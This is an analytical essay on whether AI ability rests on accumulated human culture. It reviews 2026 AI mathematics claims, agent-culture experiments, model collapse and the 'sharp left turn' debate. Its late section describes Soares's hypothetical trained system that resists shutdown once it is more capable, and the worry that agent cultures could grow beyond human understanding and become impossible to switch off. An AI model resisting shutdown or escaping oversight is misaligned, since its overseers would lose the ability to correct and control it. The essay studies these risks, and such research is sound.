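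The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the tools around it, much as a player of the digit game does better with a magic square on paper. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the expectation that models do worst in entirely new situations. But the source of the ability is unclear from the score, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on many other games, in which case the ability would come more from practice than from text. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, so they resemble chess more than laboratory research.

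### Finding a proof and making one

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from mathematics, but a mistaken claim in that field a year earlier is a reason for caution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website listing the problems called them open only because its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed rather than producing its own.

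Other tests use problems whose answers a model cannot look up. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten problems that experts had taken from their own research. The research institute Epoch AI also keeps private most of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard set. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But neither faulty questions nor retrieval can account for most of a rise that large. Still, people had already solved these problems with methods they knew, so a model could do very well by combining those methods.

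In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten previously unknown results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing, and people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces two of the results to earlier work. One, about how tightly balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions, depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. The other concerns groups, which are sets whose members combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can always approximate a complicated one in a particular way, and Astra found a group for which they cannot. The key step in its argument joined ideas from a 2016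 paper and a 2019 paper.

Both are recombinations, and the magazine attributes them to the model's patience rather than any intellectual leap. But specialists had known both papers on groups for seven years without combining them this way. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". If most human inventions are also combinations, discounting these would be inconsistent. They also weaken the comparison with a library, which holds both papers but cannot show a reader that together they answer a third question.

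Farrell and colleagues allowed that models might reveal connections no person could see. That makes their view compatible with the new results, but also harder to test, since almost any discovery uses some earlier idea. One of them, Evans, has since modified this view. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, still call AI a cultural and social technology, but describe the same models as new actors that are changing the culture they summarise.

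### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from a model it had not released. The 372 were about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the claims. OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of the 372 in full and another 27 per cent in special cases. Most of the results are proofs of general statements, and only 21 per cent are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many possibilities.

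Many of these proofs are not yet confirmed. For 42 per cent of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But Lean cannot check whether the statement being proved is the one mathematicians meant. For example, someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might type "above 2 and below 2" by mistake. No such number exists, so Lean would accept a trivial proof that does not prove the original claim. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

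A different mismatch had already appeared in OpenAI's best-known result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

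Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. Even if a third of the results failed, more than 200 would be left.

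It is harder to find out how the model reached these results. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, so a mathematician is unlikely to have steered the model towards each proof. It is less clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed, and suspect that the model posed these itself. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. It matters who chose them because choosing a question is part of what Hyland and Young did when they noticed the aeroplane, and a model that only answers other people's questions still depends on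 people for that part.

People have also been reaching results at nearly the same time as the models. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a major result when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the denial is true, the case looks like an ordinary multiple discovery, with a model as one of the discoverers. That would suggest the model started from much the same common stock of knowledge as the people.

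### A result that experts did not expect

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 and which concerns a limit on how long waves can stay sharply focused. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that three mathematicians proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and that Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the related Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's proof is supposed to settle both conjectures in any number of dimensions. This seems to extend the human record, though a proof for all dimensions may need a different method from a proof for two.

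Another result goes against the record. OpenAI says that its model has found a method that breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, cleverer methods may exist, but in the worst cases each extra choice must still multiply the work by some fixed factor. A method that took 2 to the power of √n steps would break the hypothesis. With 100 choices it would need 1,024 steps, while trying every combination would need a number of steps with 31 digits. The method OpenAI reports is not necessarily this fast.

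Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers rely on it. A model that only produced likely continuations of those papers should have kept assuming it. If the disproof is correct, the model did not simply repeat what experts believed, though it may well have built the method from techniques they had published. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are examining the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have emphasised that taking part does not mean they certify the disproof.

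### Where no computer can mark the answer

The results outside mathematics are much less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is limited evidence, since it covers only two cases and a model from before Astra. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have been extending human work that came from its conversations with the scientists rather than from its training text.

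Models have therefore done best where a computer can mark their attempts, as we would expect if their competence comes from reinforcement learning. But mathematics also has an unusually good written record, because authors set out their reasoning step by step, while much of what biologists know is never written down. The contrast between mathematics and biology fits Lupyan's theory about as well as it fits learning from practice.

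### What would tell the explanations apart

More high scores will not settle this. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about comparisons between models and people in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. Language models can match people on a version of Raven's matrices written in digits, but may solve the problems quite differently. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in one ingredient of their training.

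OpenAI could test the result about groups by training a model without the papers of 2016 and 2019 or anything that discusses them. If the model no longer found the counterexample, the original proof depended on recombining the ideas in those papers. If it still found the counterexample, it could reach those ideas by itself. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with a very large number of attempts each, would show how much practice had added. Training a large model again is expensive, but Farrell and Shalizi point to a cheaper method that can trace a model's output back to the texts that influenced it. This method requires access to both the model and its training text, which only OpenAI has for these results.

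The last of the results from 26 October concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The full problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it allows no particles without mass. OpenAI claimed only the first part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists accepted the claim on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem, but did not claim to understand fully the 1,147 pages of ordinary proof.

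The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the model extended the record by supplying labour that the field lacked. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If models make no progress on the mass gap but keep finishing work that people began, they probably depend on human groundwork more than their results so far suggest. An early proof from a model would be the strongest evidence yet that models can do without such groundwork.

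## Whether AI systems can accumulate a culture of their own

Balaban's work was more than 30 years old when OpenAI's model built on it. If models can also build on other models' work and pass on an improved version, they could accumulate a culture of their own and depend less on human groundwork. For this to happen, learners have to try different things, something has to favour the better results, others have to copy those results accurately enough to preserve them, and later learners have to develop them further.

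### Copies and learners

Knowledge is easier to copy between AI systems than between people. A company can copy a trained model exactly in minutes, whereas a student takes years to learn calculus and usually ends up knowing less of it than her teacher. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, an interview for his podcast, Patel asked Henrich whether this would give AI systems superhuman cultural learning. Patel argued that their population could grow almost without limit and that each could in effect meet all the others at once. If AIs ran an unusually good company, someone could copy the whole company 1,000 times.

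Henrich had no strong opinion about the outcome, but he agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain. He was more worried about whether AIs would have enough variation. Many innovations began as copying mistakes, he said, and others came from chance meetings. Companies in Silicon Valley cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force human societies to try new things, and a uniform population of AIs might lack such shocks. A perfect copy of a good company might also no longer work ten years later, when everything around it had changed. Henrich thought that keeping many different versions could solve this last problem.

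The worry about variation can be made more precise with his own equation, in which progress depends on how much a typical learner loses in copying (α), how widely the results vary (β) and how many learners there are (N). If copying were exact, nothing would be lost, so even a tiny population would keep all its skills. But the results wouldn't vary either, so nothing would improve, no matter how many learners there were.

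In practice, copies of a model give different answers, because chance affects each one and they can work on different problems. But they had the same training and presumably share many blind spots. If a million copies make only about 100 distinct attempts at a problem, they should count as about 100 learners. With no copying loss, 100 learners would gain 5.2β per generation and a million would gain 14.4β, so tripling the variation among the 100 would help more than increasing their number to a million. This is an inference from Henrich's equation that he did not draw himself, and nobody seems to have measured how many independent learners a million copies are equivalent to.

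Copying is also exact only for what a model learned in training. When one copy discovers something while working on a problem, the others can learn it only if they read about it or developers train them on it. Either way, the discovery has to be put into words or examples, as it does between people.

### Generations of agents

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, gave an early demonstration that artificial agents can accumulate skill. They used reinforcement learning, with no language. In one task, an agent on a grid of 49 squares had to discover the order in which to visit three kinds of goal, although it could see only the nine squares in front of it. Each generation learned as follows:

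1. On its first attempt, an agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation doing the task.
2. It saw the older agent less often on each later attempt, and on the last attempt it was alone.
3. The agent that did best on its last attempt became the example for the next generation.

The agents had first practised with a guide that knew the answer but sometimes went wrong, so they had reason to explore as well as follow. Cook and his colleagues then compared several short generations with a single agent that had the same total experience, for instance ten generations of 1,000 steps each with one agent that had 10,000. The generations did better on all the tasks, which included memorising a sequence of digits and finding a short route between cities.

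People did the selecting in these experiments by deciding that the best performer would be the next example. The tasks also had a best possible solution, so improvement had to stop once it was reached.

Later experiments have mostly used language models, which can give advice in words. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to one another. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those on GPT-4o became less so, and those on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement. But selection may not have caused these trends. If a model tends to write a slightly more generous strategy each time it is asked for a new one, generosity will rise even if the survivors are chosen at random. The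 2026 paper's own market experiment therefore included a condition without selection. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the agents do some of the selecting themselves, by proposing norms in ordinary language and voting on which one to adopt.

### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026) presents a simulated world in which nobody tells the agents what to make. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where they look for food, talk, reproduce and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave short texts on the ground for others to read, revise or destroy. Because these notes can last longer than their authors, they give the agents a way to build on earlier work. The researchers ran eight versions of this world, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. Three versions are particularly informative:

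| | Standard, with scarce food | Plentiful food and longer memory | Agents cannot read notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the population lasted | 1,671 | 419 | 2,251 |
| Notes per agent | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Highly novel notes | 0.21% | 1.06% | 0.12% |
| Complexity of the notes | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In the standard version, the longest chain of notes, each drawing on an earlier one, averaged 175 links. One chain began with greetings and offers to collaborate and led to rules for sharing energy and then a master plan. With plentiful food, agents wrote more novel notes but "rarely built systematically on prior work", and the longest chain averaged 102 links. But those populations lasted only a quarter as long, so their notes had less time to build up. The standard version still had greater depth when the researchers measured it relative to the longest chain in each run.

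The researchers interpret the standard version as cumulative culture. The notes do seem to descend from one another, although the researchers used another language model to identify which note had influenced which. It is much less clear that the notes improved. The complexity score measures vocabulary, grammar and how predictable the text is, so a master plan can score well without helping any agent find food. Populations that could not read notes lasted longest, and the researchers suggest this was because these agents had less to think about. The difference may be partly luck, since there were five runs per version, but reading the notes should have helped if they had held increasingly useful knowledge.

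### A code for an alien patient

In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a task with a clear measure of success, which was to treat a cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms and touch the patient, and the other had the list of treatments. Every character they sent used up a second. Pairs of strong models succeeded 92 per cent of the time in ordinary English when they had 2,000 seconds, but English was usually too slow when they had 150.

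Some pairs that could discuss their performance between rounds invented a code. In one pair's code, "@L12gA" meant to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The codes had something like a grammar, because agents could often use and understand new combinations. Even so, most attempts with a 150-second limit failed. Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, developed no code and never succeeded within that limit.

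The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and some asked what a symbol meant. One pair's success rate rose from 85 to 97 per cent with the newcomer, while another's fell from 94 to 55 per cent. Llama, which could not invent a code, partly learned the codes of a stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, when it was the newcomer. Its average success was low, but it too improved with more examples, and some runs went fairly well.

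Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the necessary ingredients for cumulative culture. That is reasonable for variation and transmission, since the codes differed and some were easier to pass on than others. But the new pairs had no further discussions in which to improve the code, so the experiment did not test whether improvements would accumulate.

### When models learn from models

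Models can learn from each other's text in training instead of leaving notes for each other. Training this way tends to reduce variety. Suppose a phrase appears on average in one of every 50,000 passages and a model writes 50,000 passages. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all, in which case a new model trained only on those passages would never see it. Over many generations, rare words and ideas disappear and the output becomes more uniform, a process known as model collapse.

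Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed this for ten generations with two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to produce the next generation. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, as in "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student". This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The same rise and fall occurred when the first passages were already very regular, so the rise did not come only from removing irregular sentences in the original text.

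The researchers also tried keeping only 70 per cent of the passages in each generation. The structure survived when they kept the passages that scored best on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them, but not when they chose passages at random. The main problem therefore seems to be copying without selecting for usefulness, rather than machine-written text itself. In mathematics, a program that keeps only correct proofs could do this selecting. The models were small and old and learned only from their own output, so the results don't show how fast a model would lose variety if its training also included new human writing.

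People who use the same models may become more alike too. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that short stories by people who could get ideas from a language model were better on average but more similar to each other. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, used Henrich's model to work out where this could lead. They assumed that people who ask AI for suggestions lose 20 per cent less in copying and have results that vary 5 per cent less. For people who let AI do most of the work, both figures fall by half. With 100 learners and a skill for which α/β is 5, Henrich's equation gives these results:

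| | Typical learner falls short of the teacher by | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5β | 0.18β |
| AI makes suggestions | 4β | 0.92β |
| AI does most of the work | 2.5β | 0.09β |

In the researchers' simulation, the typical person did best by leaving most of the work to AI, but a population in which everyone did so improved most slowly. That population was ahead at first, but one that used AI for suggestions overtook it after 18 generations. People who copied successful neighbours still ended up letting AI do the work, unless they belonged to fairly separate groups that competed with one another. These results depend on the assumed percentages. If AI reduced mistakes without making people's results more alike, it would speed up accumulation.

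### What Go players learned

The best evidence about how machines affect human variety comes from the board game Go, and it suggests that they can increase it. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using another program, KataGo, to estimate how much worse each move was than the best one available. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, explains that the program judging the moves has to be better than people, because a program of human strength could not recognise an improvement in human play.

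The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games earlier in the game. These new moves had been clearly worse than familiar ones, by 0.61 points on the researchers' index, but after 2016 the difference shrank to 0.09.

Memorising the programs' moves could explain only part of the professionals' improvement. The 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line, and moves after the 20th, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to such programs, but the timing makes any other cause hard to believe. Players seem to have learned principles from the programs and applied them to new positions.

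Researchers have also taught such principles deliberately. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned without human games. The researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another program and that did not appear in human play. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with some of the continuations AlphaZero had considered. All four did better afterwards. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and practice with unusual positions may account for some of the improvement.

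Go players could compare the programs' moves with thousands of years of tradition and use game results to judge which new ideas worked. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story idea has no equivalent test. Machines may therefore increase human variety where people can check what they learn and reduce it where people accept the first good answer. The same machines will later learn from what people do with the machines' ideas. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes language models as products of culture that now filter and recombine it. A culture belonging only to machines might therefore be hard to find outside a laboratory.

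### What would count

To count as cumulative culture, a technique would have to improve over several generations of agents, by a measure the agents could not influence, until none of them could have worked it out alone. A long chain of notes is not enough, and neither is one successful handover of a code. The agents would also have to choose for themselves what to copy, because if people pick the best results each time, the culture is partly human.

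Mathematics would be a good place to test this, because Lean can check each proof. Researchers could run the same model, without further training, in three setups with equal computing power. The first would be a group of agents that could use one another's proofs, and the second a group in which each agent could use only its own. The third would be a single agent with as much time as all the agents in either group combined, as in Cook's comparison. If only the first group kept proving harder theorems, and its later proofs relied on its earlier ones, it would have a cumulative culture in much the same sense as human mathematicians. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts cannot show this, because nearly all the results came from one agent working alone on one prompt.

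## What the dispute implies for predictions about advanced AI

Many forecasts of what AI systems will do once they go beyond human knowledge start from human history. Natural selection produced a creature that went far beyond anything selection had prepared it for, and some researchers think training an AI could do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gave the best-known versions of this argument in 2022, Yudkowsky in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* and Soares in *A central AI alignment problem*. It runs roughly as follows:

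1. Natural selection favoured ancestral humans only for passing on their genes.
2. In doing so, it produced a mind that could reason about almost anything.
3. That mind mastered unrelated fields very quickly by evolutionary standards. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers.
4. People's aims did not come to match selection's. Even when they understood evolution, they did not set out to have as many descendants as possible. They invented contraception.
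5. Training an AI is also a search that rewards outward results, so it may produce general ability together with aims that nobody intended.

Soares calls the moment when such ability appears a "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to carry over to unfamiliar situations, but not its alignment, the match between its aims and the ones its developers intended. Yudkowsky argues that this is because experience corrects false beliefs but not unwanted aims. An engineer with a false theory of combustion will see her rockets fail and can revise the theory, but someone with strange aims can understand the world perfectly and keep those aims.

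In Soares's example, a company trains a system to let certain characters remove it from computer games and to answer moral questions correctly. The training seems to have worked. When the system later becomes much more capable, it resists shutdown, because it can achieve almost any aim better if it is still running. Soares does not assume that the system redesigns itself to become more capable, since people surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

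### The premise in dispute

The cultural view disputes the claim that humans mastered new domains through individual reasoning. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, quotes Henrich as attributing human adaptability to learning from others and "not to our raw brainpower". If he is right, humans reached the Moon because a large population could draw on thousands of years of stored knowledge, and natural selection never produced a mind that could have done it alone. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise disputes that humans owe their success to individual intelligence.

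The timing of technological progress favours the cultural view. Human brains reached their present size long before anyone built a rocket. Yudkowsky himself places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and most technology later still. If general reasoning had been enough, these advances should have come sooner. But the delay does not show that reasoning contributed little, because people may have needed both a capable mind and a large stock of knowledge for it to work on.

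Yudkowsky also takes culture into account. He writes that cultural evolution "programmed" people more and more as technology advanced, and he treats this as one reason their behaviour departed from what selection had favoured. Soares mentions the objection that culture was the decisive invention, and that nothing already part of human culture could outdo people in the same way. He declines to argue the point and says only that people who deny a problem will not solve it, which is true whether or not the problem is real.

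### Learning that died with the learner

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope used the role of culture to argue that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. He reasoned as follows:

1. Animals learn during their lives far faster than their species changes genetically.
2. When they die, nearly everything they have learned dies with them, so it does not build up.
3. Human culture saves part of it. Once people could pass on a growing amount of what they had learned, progress no longer had to wait for genetic change.
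4. AI developers do not discard learning on this scale, so they have no comparable reserve to release.

Pope estimated the size of the human reserve. If a brain makes only two small changes a second, then in a generation of 20 years it makes

2 × 31.5 million × 20 = 1.26 billion

changes, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it should still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This treats one change in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and nobody knows the real exchange rate. But the estimate can be badly wrong without affecting Pope's point. If culture preserved only one part in 10 million, it would still be more than 100 times as fast.

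Pope's claim about AI depends on how developers use their computing power. Evolution ran an enormous number of separate lifetimes and kept almost nothing from each. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, and the search for better designs takes a much smaller share. They do usually train each new model from scratch, which wastes what the old one learned, but Pope thinks the waste is modest because each model uses so much more computing power than its predecessor. Suppose that it uses ten times as much. All the earlier models together then used

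1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the newest, so recovering everything spent on them would add only about 11 per cent.

Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly, either because AI systems help with AI research or because they run their own rapid cycles of experiments. He expects this progress to be less abrupt than humanity's was, and thinks researchers can study both processes in existing systems before they become dangerous.

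### Was culture only more data?

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, objects that many animals pass on what they have learned. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do so, which Kulveit thinks could support a lot of imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable and the means already existed, it is odd that no other species advanced as humans did.

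Kulveit thinks that culture may have been a new kind of search, in which ideas spread and competed, and that it found advantages such as fire, symbols and trade. He imagines that repeating a certain 128-bit string, about as long as 16 typed letters, casts a spell that greatly improves survival. A species might be able to remember and teach far longer strings for a million years and gain nothing from it until somebody happened on the right one. Its chances of survival would then improve suddenly, even though its capacity for passing on information had not grown.

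Pope answers that other species already pass on what they learn, but only a limited amount of it. Suppose an animal learns ten useful things on its own and can teach at most five. Every generation after the first will know 15. If it could teach everything it knew, the total would grow by ten each generation. Learning from parents therefore gives most animals a fixed advantage, but gives humans one that keeps growing. Pope adds that he was not trying to explain why this happened only in humans, and that a reserve of wasted learning was necessary for the human take-off but may not have been sufficient.

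Kulveit doubts that other animals already teach as much as they can. They may teach little because the downsides of teaching more would outweigh the benefits. He also thinks that making Pope's theory more general makes it more plausible but less informative about AI. He is right that Pope claimed too much, because nobody can be sure that AI development lacks whatever made human culture take off without knowing what that was. But not knowing this also weakens the case for a sharp left turn, and Kulveit himself is sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution, including those about sudden jumps.

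Kulveit also thinks that AI training is plainly wasteful. Someone could teach GPT-4 something new in one conversation, but the lesson would not carry over to the next. This resembles the loss of knowledge at death in Pope's account. If developers found a good way to make such lessons permanent, a model might learn from millions of conversations at once, which could be the kind of reserve that Pope says is missing. Neither has measured how large it is.

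Yudkowsky has since given more weight to one difference between evolution and training, which is that training can put far more information into a model than selection can put into a genome. In 2022 he expected critics to raise this difference as an objection, and he advised readers to be sceptical of them. He and Soares call it the most important difference they know of in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest it may explain why the models of about 2024 still seemed shallower than people.

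### The Ev story

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has explained only part of human progress. People generate and pass on ideas, select the better ones, and build on those. Pope concentrates on passing ideas on, which language models do very well. Byrnes argued that the models available when he wrote could not accumulate improvements by selecting better ideas. When scientists find a mistake, they stop believing it and the next textbook leaves it out, but identifying a mistake in one conversation did not change what a model had learned in training.

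Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of drives, such as hunger and a liking for sweet food, then leaves them alone. When she returns in 2025, they have nuclear weapons, video games and hormonal contraception, although their brains are much the same and nobody has given them better training material. They produced all this themselves, and he thinks an AI with the same three abilities could do likewise.

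This version of the argument does not assume that people succeed because of individual intellect. It fits the cultural view at least as well, because Ev's humans changed by accumulating knowledge. But it requires an AI, or a group of them, to accumulate knowledge without people, which experiments with populations of agents have not yet shown. Models have proved new theorems since Byrnes wrote, but he had already set aside problems whose answers a computer can check. He is more interested in how people made progress in mathematics before they had programs to check proofs, and in subjects like law and economics, which have no such programs. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

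### A limit on machines or an advantage?

People who agree that human competence comes mainly from accumulated knowledge can draw opposite conclusions about AI. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that starts from Henrich's work, concludes that no system can become competent without enough data, however intelligent it is. The engineers who sent people to the Moon could let rockets fail, and the astronauts trained in simulators. The essay argues that an AI attempting something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would also have to fail first, and that people would probably notice.

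The essay supports this with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as developers enlarge the model and its training text. Researchers often use a formula like this:

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of text. E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited, and A, B, a and b are constants researchers estimate from experiments. If D stays the same, increasing N reduces only the middle term, so the gains shrink and eventually almost stop. The essay compares this with human intelligence and asks whether a reader would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to the next 50 years of research papers.

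But the formula is about predicting text and does not limit what a system can work out from the text it has. The essay accepts that Go programs could produce their own data by playing against themselves, and much of mathematics now seems to allow something similar. The essay's argument is stronger for biology or engineering, where answers come from experiments that may take months. Its claim that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence also goes well beyond the evidence from comparing apes with toddlers.

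Byrnes argues that experiments are not the only bottleneck. Some scientists have made much more progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they had a better sense of which measurements to make and what the results meant. Published papers also contain many useful results that nobody has analysed properly. Suppose a project takes people ten months of thinking and ten months of experiments. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would finish in 10.1 months, just under twice as fast as people. If better judgement also let it skip four-fifths of the experiments, it would finish in 2.1 months. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how many experiments good judgement can make unnecessary, which probably varies a great deal between fields.

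Others think that a theory based on accumulation should make people expect more from AI. In the discussion after a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, one participant said that people accumulate knowledge slowly because they age and die, need sleep, have to specialise, and cannot copy themselves. None of these limits need apply to a machine. An AI that had read the whole written record could therefore start where human culture is now and add to it faster than people can.

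Another participant, who broadly accepted Henrich's theory, was more cautious, and argued that the great change came when a species became able to accumulate culture at all. Accumulating it slightly faster would not produce another such change. Early humans had no rivals with a culture of their own, whereas an AI only a little better than people would join an existing economy, like a brilliant professor whom employers could copy. This is a good reason not to expect a small advantage to have the effect that culture had on apes. It is much less reassuring if the advantage is large or grows as AI systems improve their successors.

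*Limits to Learning* places a limit on the individual, but it also warns that if companies let AI agents run part of the economy, the agents as a group could develop a separate culture that people did not understand. This culture could grow quickly because agents are easy to duplicate, and people might come to depend on it too much to shut it down.

Some of those discussing the debate concluded that predictions about AI do not depend on whether individual reasoning or accumulated culture made humans powerful, because machines need not take the same route. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, had suggested that people needed to learn from one another because brains can grow only so large and lives are short. An AI has neither problem, so in principle it might do better by learning on its own. In practice, he expected it to learn from others as well, because that would let it use what people already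 know.

AI could become competent in new domains by a different route from the one humans took. This possibility weakens both sides' arguments, because it makes the speed of the human rise weak evidence for a sudden jump in AI and the slow growth of human knowledge weak evidence for a limit. Forecasters would then have to rely mainly on how AI systems themselves learn.

### Do values come with the skills?

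Henrich includes emotions and motivations, along with knowledge and skills, in what people must learn from others to survive. A child who learns to share food learns how to divide it and to feel ashamed of keeping too much. If people learn norms the same way they learn techniques, a model trained on the human record might acquire both. Henrich was writing about people, so applying his claim to AI is an inference.

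Byrnes summarises a related reason for optimism from Pope and Beren Millidge, another AI researcher. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a worse plague, for example, but are firmly against anyone making one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet, so its values might carry over to new situations even better than its skills.

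Commenters on Byrnes's essay add that developers can specify what they want in far more detail than evolution could. Evolution relied on simple signals, such as a sweet taste, which now lead people to eat ice cream. Models can learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people value, and developers can write further rules for them. One commenter argues that an aim expressed through a learned concept, such as human flourishing, should survive changes in circumstances better than a taste for sugar.

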